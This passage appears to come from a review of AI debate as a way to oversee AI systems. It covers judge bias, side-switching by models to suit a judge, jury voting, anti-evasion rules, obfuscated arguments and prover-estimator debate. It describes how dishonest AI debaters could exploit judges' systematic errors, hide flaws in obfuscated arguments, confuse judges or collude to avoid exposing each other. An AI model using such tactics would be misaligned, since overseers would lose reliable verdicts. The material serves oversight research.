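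Collman considered several remedies. Allowing only "yes" or "no" answers would mostly solve the problem in practice, but debaters could no longer point out that a question rests on a misunderstanding. Developers could look for a judge who always follows the rules, but a good enough debater might persuade that judge to break them. Having judges check small steps separately should help, because each judge would see less of the case for breaking the rules.

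An exam would also help, if all its questions were about the original subject. Neither Bob's advice, however valuable, nor a warning that the building was on fire would earn any credit on an arithmetic exam.

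## Judges who bring beliefs and weaknesses of their own

Collman's judges abandon their instructions because a debater gives them a good reason to. Judges can also depart from a criterion unintentionally, by favoring what they already believe or losing track of an argument. Debaters in training respond to the judge's actual decisions, so these habits affect what they learn to say.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest AI judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error of its own, although the honest debater had often pointed out the real flaw in the other side's case. Of the 12 about general knowledge, six had ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater won by interpreting them to suit its answer. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to consider only part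 of the question.

Detailed rules don't guarantee consistent judging. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the researchers told debaters that the judge would ignore speaking style and treat unanswered arguments as conceded, much like the high-school rule Demski considered. They used a panel of AI judges to keep the criteria consistent across debates, but the panel was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers based their main conclusions on other evidence.

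Kovařík and Carey warned in 2019 that debaters might find a "bug" in a human judge, as they might in software. A debater could also try bribes or threats, which work as long as the judge believes the debater can follow through. The critic's exaggerated claims in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues are a milder case.

### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether you already agree with its conclusion. Deans-Browne and Singmann reported in the journal *Cognition* in 2026 that people's prior beliefs affect how good an everyday argument seems more than the argument's quality does.

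Having prior beliefs doesn't make a judge biased. Suppose the used-car buyer trusts the seller and starts at +2, an 80% chance of a good buy, instead of 0. The five facts add up to −2, so an unbiased buyer who hears them all ends at 0, or 50%. A buyer with belief bias might give the three defects only half their proper weight and end at

2 + 3 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = +3,

which is 89%. The evidence was against the car overall, but this buyer now likes it more than before.

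Bob would need twice as many defects to have the same effect on this buyer. If Alice and Bob could choose their sides, both would have a reason to defend the car.

### Choosing the side that suits the judge

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested whether language models choose sides this way. The researchers gave four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion. They asked each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They then described a judge whose personality conflicted with the model's view and asked the model which side it would prefer to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes.

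The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but rarely did so when the researchers didn't describe the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often when they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

The researchers told the judge that decided the debates to be objective, so it had no such personality. The experiment therefore shows which side the models predicted would be more persuasive, but not whether switching sides would have helped them win.

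All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own views, perhaps partly because the judge, another language model, shared those views. The judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, even though the debaters varied, and the researchers concluded that its own beliefs probably had a substantial influence on its decisions. Some positions may also have been easier to defend. In either case, a debater could have won more often with its own view without arguing better for it.

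### Persuasive arguments and good arguments

The researchers also had GPT-5 compare arguments without deciding the debate. They gave it two arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it, without telling it which was which. GPT-5 judged them separately on relevance, clarity and evidence, and on whether they attacked the other side.

For all four models, GPT-5 rated arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant than arguments for it. They also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opposing position more. In people, defending a view they don't hold can take more effort and produce a more elaborate case. The researchers suggest that this may explain the results, but they don't know whether it applies to AI systems.

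A debater can therefore win more often with arguments that get lower ratings when judged separately. One reason is that a verdict depends on what the judge already thought of the conclusion, while an argument's clarity can be rated without considering the conclusion. In this experiment, though, the models that decided the debates were different from those that rated the arguments, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in how the models assess arguments.

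Rewarding debaters for quality ratings instead of wins would give them less reason to flatter the judge's beliefs. But it would reward a clear, well-organized case for a false answer. This study can't show which measure more often favors the true answer, because its questions had no agreed answers.

### Covid claims and judges on both sides

Questions with known answers can show whether debate helps people whose beliefs are mistaken. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested this with 34 people who held mainstream beliefs about Covid and 34 skeptics. They judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They answered before and after questioning GPT-4o advisers over three rounds, with one adviser in each of the 448 consultancies and two in each of the 448 debates.

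| Judges' beliefs | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so holding mainstream beliefs about Covid helped little in judging specific claims. For example, someone who believes that masks work may wrongly reject the claim about cloth masks.

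Debate made both mainstream judges and skeptics about 7 percentage points more accurate. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate. This explains the gap the researchers emphasize, with debate beating consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 among skeptics. When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for skeptics.

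Debate's main advantage over consultancy was protecting correct beliefs. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The two methods did not differ significantly in how often they corrected wrong answers, including among judges who were confident in a wrong answer (33.3% for debate and 41.9% for consultancy).

Debate also left people with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

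The researchers also gave AI judges the demographics and Covid beliefs of the human participants. These judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they didn't, so knowing the persona gave the dishonest side no obvious advantage. GPT-4o was right less often without a persona (69.8%), but personas didn't make it agree more often with the human participants after debates (66.1% with personas, 67.9% without). AI judges of this kind may therefore be a poor way to find out how biased people will react. The researchers tested climate claims only with AI judges.

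### 507 people and ten unfamiliar technologies

Many people had already heard the arguments about Covid. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study on less familiar subjects, such as exascale computers and images of black holes. They recruited 507 people online, and each took part in only one debate or consultancy. About half began with a false general belief about the technology.

One false belief was that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The debate was about a more specific question, such as US policy in the 1970s. One debater said that the government had banned supersonic passenger flights, which is true, and the other said that it had funded research and then given up. Someone who thought such aircraft had never existed would naturally prefer the second answer. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of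 up to 100 words.

Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, among judges who read a debate on their own, but not among those who questioned a consultant (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The gain from debate is less certain than it looks. The percentages imply that this group had 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. Even 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The other groups started near 50%, so this group's low start may have been partly bad luck, and some of its improvement may be a return to normal. Some further evidence that debate helps comes from people who read a debate before discussing it in groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before any discussion, although this gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

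Judges who were more confident after reading a debate were right more often. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who judged alone with those who later joined a discussion. Of all these judges, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident.

#### Testing a related question

Another group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. After the debate about US policy, for example, the question might be whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. This task resembles the exams that researchers have proposed for measuring insight, because memorizing the winning answer would not help a judge with the new question.

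Judges' accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. Carro and colleagues see this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because final accuracy was almost the same when they asked about the debated question. But the result was not significantly better than chance, and the groups were so small that the true difference between the two kinds of question could be more than 10 points in either direction.

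The design also made it easier for learning to carry over, because the researchers required each debater to argue consistently with the general belief behind its answer. A judge who learned that supersonic aircraft existed could guess that the crash involved a commercial flight without understanding anything else about such aircraft.

### AI judges with their own knowledge and with assigned beliefs

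The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no beliefs to adopt.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
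| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges already knew the answers, so debate could add little, unlike in the story debates.

When the researchers assigned beliefs to Claude Sonnet 4, debate hardly changed its overall accuracy because it had opposite effects for true and false beliefs. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the assigned belief was true, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. The judge became more likely to follow its assigned belief after hearing both sides, which is consistent with belief bias. Consultancy made it less likely to follow the belief, whether true or false.

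The judge may also have been following its instructions, which let it revise the assigned belief only if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Results differed by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief went from 3.5% to 20.2%.

### Errors that a debater can aim for

Debaters can exploit a mistake that a judge makes consistently, while random mistakes add noise to training. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026). Voudouris, Witte and Akata apply this concern to debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which, according to Carro and colleagues, shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They call urgently for solutions and argue that diverse juries might help.

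The danger is greatest when debaters can choose which small question the judge finally decides. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why a low average error rate offers little protection. Suppose a judge is wrong on only 2% of the questions that people normally ask. Trained debaters may steer their arguments towards strange questions, and the judge could be wrong on most of those.

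The post proposes a rule to limit the damage from a judge's errors. Alice tries to prove a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may pick a category covering no more than 2% of questions and replace the judge's answers in that category with any he likes. Alice then wins only if her argument would survive errors in any such category. This works in theory for debaters with unlimited ability.

One commenter pointed out that the rule might also defeat true claims. If the question is whether a computer program ever stops, every judgment about that program may fall within a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob can overrule them all. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions without known answers. The person who replied suggested having larger, more expert teams check some answers. Developers could also raise Bob's allowance until it prevented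 useful work and then lower it slightly, though the same person admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

### Why a jury needs different mistakes

A jury can help if its members don't share weaknesses. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 2% of questions, and their mistakes are independent. A majority will be wrong on only about 0.12% of questions (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³). A dishonest debater has to find a question that at least two judges get wrong. But if the judges are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong on 2% of questions, however many copies there are.

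Voting can also make verdicts less accurate. The majority of three independent judges is right 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

AI judges often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, only slightly more than the best single judge at 89.55%, because the top judges shared most of their errors. Combining judges with different weaknesses might work better, but developers would need to know which questions each judge gets wrong, and they won't know this for questions without known answers.

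Judges may also tend to make the same kind of mistake. Elasky and colleagues found that accepting wrong solutions accounted for at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats they reviewed. If every juror is too willing to accept solutions, a vote won't correct the bias.

### What the October study found about juries

Carro and colleagues tested both ordinary voting and voting weighted by confidence. If two judges choose Alice with 40% confidence each and a third chooses Bob with 90%, Alice wins an ordinary vote, but Bob wins the weighted one by 90 to 80.

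Weighted voting gave people their highest accuracy in the study, 65.3% after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. With ordinary voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both gains were statistically significant. The researchers calculated these results by combining people's answers from the earlier experiments, so the results are not separate evidence that debate works. Letting people discuss the debate for a few minutes didn't help. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

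AI juries gained less. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs rose from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting, which was not a significant gain. Seven copies did not do significantly better than three. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus made them less accurate, because judges in the minority often gave in. In three-judge panels, 53.8% of those judges changed their answer when the panel had to agree, compared with 25.1% when it didn't.

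Judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, unless the panel mixed different models. The table shows how often they changed their answer when the panel didn't have to agree.

| Panel | Minority judge was right and changed | Minority judge was wrong and changed |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
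| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. This suggests that diversity helps, but the mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the different models may not account for the whole gain. With three judges, the effect of mixing could have been due to chance.

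The researchers didn't have mixed panels of AI models vote, which would most directly test whether different models' mistakes cancel out. Their debaters also had no chance to learn what fools a particular jury. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial that a jury can withstand the most misleading claims a debater could find, but average accuracy against untrained debaters doesn't measure this.

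If votes are weighted by confidence, trained debaters might also learn to win by making a few mistaken jurors very sure. In the October study, consultants made people more confident without making them more accurate. UK AISI lists weighting training signals by raters' confidence as an open research question.

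## Rules that reward more than the final verdict

Juries and weighted votes still reduce a whole debate to a single verdict. Other rules reward or punish specific things a debater does. Under these rules, a debater can lose for misleading the judge or win for admitting a doubt, regardless of which answer it defends.

### Exposed falsehoods and admitted ignorance

In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that judges punish debaters for misleading statements that their opponents expose, and reward debaters who admit ignorance and justify it.

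The penalty gives debaters a reason to correct false impressions that don't affect the answer. In the oil stain case, the buyer will reject the car even if Alice explains that the stain came from the old engine, so she can win the debate with that explanation only because of the penalty.

The penalty doesn't stop debaters from leaving out facts, such as a crash that only Alice knows about. It also makes every statement risky. Demski's first-falsehood rule made statements even riskier, because a debater could lose without the opponent exposing anything.

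Rewarding debaters for admitting ignorance makes them disclose why a question is hard. In the holiday debate, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Developers would notice if debaters claimed ignorance too often, but they might not notice if Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob couldn't win by pointing that out.

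### OpenAI's rules against evasion

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues tested debate by having people argue about tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. When the honest debater asked whether uneven density in the ice would matter, the dishonest one asked what that meant and then posed a new question.

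The researchers responded to each tactic with a new rule. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), list the later additions.

| Tactic | Rule | What a debater has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging questions and changing the subject | One contested sub-claim decides the debate | Which objections it accepts and which it disputes |
| Making true claims that mislead when put together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer | How the claims add up |
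| Exploiting claims that are neither clearly true nor false | The judge decides which answer is better, not which is true | Its own answer to each sub-question |
| Changing what a word means | Cross-examination | A definition, before it knows which one will help |
| Raising the same question again and again | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next topic | Which dispute it considers worth the price |
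| Overstating certainty | A score for accurate probabilities | How sure it is |

Under the rule about sub-claims, each debater makes an argument of two to four claims and objects to the other's. The debaters then concede or contest each objection, and one contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. Because the last round decides the debate, a debater can't drop a weak point and win on another. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

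Asking which answer is better avoids arguments about what counts as true. For example, "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false because France has no king. A debater who dislikes an opponent's answer to a sub-question can propose a better one, and the judge learns more from that than from a denial.

Cross-examination deals with shifting definitions. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between" includes 5, the second range contains two primes, but Alice has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second range contains only one. Alice could use whichever meaning protected the claim Bob attacked.

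The rule lets Bob question a copy of Alice saved when she made the statement. The copy doesn't know what came later, so it can't tell which meaning will help Alice. Bob can question it about ten times and show the judge any of the answers. If the copy is consistent, he attacks the claim that its definition makes false. If it isn't, he shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't copy themselves, so Barnes and colleagues suggested that the questions go to a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

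Rewarding only wins can favor a debater who overstates its confidence, and scoring the debaters' probabilities logarithmically corrects this. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores only 0.03 bits more than the honest one when the claim is true and 7.6 bits less when it is false, so it scores about 0.12 bits less on average.

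### An error that neither side can find

These rules assume that an honest debater who knows an argument is wrong can say where the error is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by making an obfuscated argument.

Suppose the question is whether an enormous number is prime. It is in fact the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal what divides it. The debate could go like this:

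1. Alice says that the number is prime because nothing up to its square root divides it.
2. She splits that range in two, at a point where a hidden factor would be equally likely to lie on either side, and says that neither part contains one.
3. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could find the factor, and RSA encryption relies on that being impractical.
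4. Bob guesses, and Alice splits the part he chose in the same way.
5. After ten splits, Bob has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having reached the part with the factor.

Bob can present a proof that the quick test works, but Alice can say that it contains a mistake she can't locate. The judge now has two long arguments and the same complaint about each. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in Alice's. In a feature debate, more time would have helped against distracting evidence, but here Bob has nothing more to say. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because Alice doesn't know where the error in her own argument is and has no inconsistent story to expose.

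Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, who might see that mistakes in a short proof are easier to find than factors of a huge number. But they thought they could build less obvious versions for every physics question they had studied. To build one, they pick a sub-claim that an honest debater might plausibly make and that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The dishonest debater assumes the sub-claim, uses it to support the answer, and defends each new claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has many false claims to build on.

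Honest arguments can look just as fragile. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest physics arguments, which took around 30 claims per argument. At the bottom level, the debaters' confidence in a claim differed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100% against 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

An expert may recognize an obfuscated argument because it approaches the problem in an unnatural way. But that intuition comes from having solved many similar problems, and is hard to justify to a judge who hasn't. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. An argument could meet that standard by being short, or by being robust enough to fail only if it contained many errors.

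### Paying debaters for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each sub-claim is to be true and how that depends on whether the others are true. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She then divides that sub-claim, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to decide.

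Bob therefore discloses how much he doubts each part without having to find the error. Alice has to say where his doubts are mistaken.

#### How the payments work

The game is zero-sum. With *d* splits, Alice first receives r^(d+1) times the probability that Bob gives her answer. The number r is less than 1. Each later payment is

r^k × a × (m − p),

where k counts down from *d* to 0. Here p is the probability Bob gave the claim under discussion, and m is the probability that follows from his estimates for its parts. The last payment has k = 0, and m is then the judge's decision, 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice chooses a. She sets it to +1 if she thinks p is too low, −1 if she thinks it is too high, and 0 if it seems about right. (The actual protocol draws random outcomes from Bob's probabilities, which gives the same payments on average.)

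Suppose Alice's false conclusion depends on 100 claims, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives her conclusion a probability of 0% and each claim 99%. If Alice says that 99% is too low for some claim, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the claim is true and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so Bob defeats the argument without finding the error.

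#### Why honest arguments need to be stable

Bob could use the same method against an honest argument, and the protocol prevents this only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ, so each payment counts ρ times as much as the one before.

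In the earlier example about scientific papers, Alice correctly said that most of 99 papers supported an assumption. If about two thirds do, ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, a single mistake overturns the conclusion and ρ is 50. The table shows an honest Alice's average payoff, which Bob wants to keep low, if the protocol is set for ρ = 4 and she splits her argument once.

| What Bob does | 66 papers support the assumption | 50 papers support it |
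|---|---|---|
| Gives honest probabilities | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Denies the majority but is honest about each paper | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Denies the majority and spreads the doubt across the supporting papers | 0.26 | 0.02 |

With 66 supporting papers, Bob has to give each one a 26% chance of being mislabeled to make his denial consistent. Alice earns 0.26 when the judge checks one, so Bob would have done better to be honest. With 50 papers, he has to give each only a 2% chance of being mislabeled, so he does better by lying.

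Alice therefore has a reason to disclose backup evidence that she would leave out of a short debate. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an obfuscated argument to a program with all its logic in one giant function, which probably has bugs that nobody can locate. To earn Bob's confidence, the programmer would need to supply enough tests that the program would still seem sound if a few tests proved unreliable.

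#### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does, if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable. It also shows that if she answers only 80% of questions correctly, some strategy for Bob can hold her to about 80% of that amount, even when her arguments are unstable. Instability can therefore make the protocol reject a correct argument, but it doesn't make lying advantageous.

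The researchers corrected the definition of stability in July 2026 after three new co-authors found an error in the main theorem. The original definition limited how much the conclusion could depend on conditional probabilities, while the corrected one uses the overall probability of each sub-claim.

Bob's strategy doesn't need much more computation than Alice's if each split has few parts. But the proof's bound on his work grows at least eightfold with every additional part, so the guarantee wouldn't be practical in the example with 99 papers, which only illustrates how the payments work. The reward for honesty also shrinks with each split. With ρ = 4 and five splits, training might need roughly a thousand debates to produce a useful signal, still far fewer than the 100,000 needed if Bob had to find one error by choosing at random among ten parts at every level.

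Barnes commented that the protocol doesn't solve the problem in her original examples. She had wanted a way to tell honest arguments that are large and fragile from obfuscated ones, and this protocol rejects both. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that arguments with enough independent evidence can be made stable, but they don't know how often such evidence exists or whether people can recognize it as independent.

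Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes similar debaters, and that Alice could mislead Bob if she were a much stronger or very different model. He also called consistent human errors a big issue. For example, if people always consider gloomy claims improbable, Alice can choose sub-claims on which people's judgments contradict each other. Bob then loses either by disagreeing with the judge or by being inconsistent.

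### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with this protocol on questions about long passages. They began with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, as both prover and estimator, and used stronger models to decide whether the final claims were true. They report that the debaters fell into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or giving no useful information.

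Their measurements mostly show that the models learned very little. The prover barely changed from the original model, and its average reward was usually negative. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a debate by a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

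Guan and Hou think the cause is a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, not just the size of the models. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The theory assumes that the prover can divide a claim into relevant parts, so an experiment with a prover that can't do this doesn't test the theory. The models deciding the final claims also gave inconsistent rewards. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for 120 steps took four days, and its results were no better.

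The set-up also differed from the protocol. The researchers trained the estimator to match the stronger models' verdicts on sub-claims instead of rewarding it according to the rules of the game. They kept the debates shallow and never tested obfuscated arguments. Their results show that the protocol is hard to put into practice with small models, but provide little evidence about whether it would stop a capable model from hiding an error.

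### Letting a debate end undecided

Judges could also decline to choose a winner. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an agenda from Anthropic and New York University in which a debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete, convincing case. An obfuscated argument would then be less likely to produce a wrong verdict. Debaters would have to lay out enough of their case to convince the judge, instead of just doing better than the opponent. The accepted tradeoff is that some questions might take a great deal of resources to settle, or be impossible to settle. In the update's experiments, the judge still had to choose one of two answers.

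The effect on debaters depends on what they receive for an undecided debate. Kovařík, whom Demski quotes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, considers a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Suppose the debater has a 50% chance of winning without mentioning the flaw. Mentioning it would raise that chance to 55% if the judge follows the explanation, but the judge has a 10% chance of getting confused and being unable to decide. The debater would then win 49.5% of the time and lose 40.5%, and the other 10% of debates would end undecided.

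If an undecided debate counts as a draw, the debater should mention the flaw, because doing so mostly turns losses into draws. If both debaters lose when the judge can't decide, mentioning the flaw raises the chance of losing from 50% to 50.5%, so the debater should keep quiet. Penalizing unclear debates can therefore lead debaters to hide the kind of problem that people most need help to see.

Counting them as draws has a drawback too, because a debater who expects to lose can gain by confusing the judge. An obfuscated argument might no longer win, but it could still save a debater with the wrong answer from losing.

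### Rewards that are not zero-sum

Demski's proposal for scoring each reply would also let both debaters lose points. A debater gets 1 point for convincingly refuting the previous statement and loses 2 if the opponent refutes the debater's own statement. Conceding doesn't change a debater's score.

In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a home that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues avoid unhealthy food. The second concedes. Each has refuted the other once, so both end with a score of −1. In an ordinary zero-sum debate, the second AI would have had a reason to invent another objection, but under these rules it does better to admit that it has no good answer.

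If debaters lost only 1 point for being refuted, a false reply that earned 1 point would at worst leave their score unchanged, and would raise it whenever the debate ended before the opponent could answer.

But the 2-point penalty can discourage honest objections. Suppose Alice lies and Bob can refute her. Refuting her gains him 1 point, but he then loses 2 if she convincingly rebuts him with another lie. If he thinks the chance of that is above 50%, he should concede and leave her original lie unchallenged. Shah considered this worse than what happens in a zero-sum debate, and Demski agreed that it was a serious problem.

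Every successful refutation also lowers the debaters' combined score by 1 point. Two copies of the same model could therefore earn a higher combined score by never pointing out each other's mistakes. Kovařík warned that any departure from fully opposed rewards is likely to create this kind of conflict.

Demski saw one advantage that doesn't depend on the judge. Since neither debater has to defend a false answer, developers could penalize both for signs of deception they found inside the models. In an ordinary debate, where the two sides defend opposing answers, such a penalty could stop one side from arguing.

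### Measuring how much a protocol favors honesty

Researchers who compare these rules by judge accuracy can be misled. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) shows this with a protocol in which the judge believes whatever an AI says. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. The trusting judge would therefore be very accurate, although the protocol gives the AI no reason to be honest.

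They propose measuring the agent score difference instead:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after the AI has argued for that instead. These come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. The trusting judge assigns 1 in both cases, so the difference is zero. A negative score means the AI persuades the judge more when it argues for the wrong answer than when it argues for the correct one.

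When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same debate whichever one the researchers are scoring, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and the measure becomes the judge's log-odds for the correct answer.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the arguing AIs could use a calculator, but the judge couldn't. Debate had the highest score. Consultancy scored lower than letting the judge answer alone, perhaps because the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to mislead. A single argument with no questions from the judge did no better than the judge alone. The number of turns made no significant difference, nor did having debaters speak simultaneously instead of in sequence.

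The researchers produced the lies by telling models to defend wrong answers. Using the score therefore means assuming that those lies are about as persuasive as the ones a deceptive system would choose. The score also depends only on the judge's final probabilities, so a used-car debate that revealed only the rust would score the same as one that revealed all five facts if both left the judge with the same probabilities.
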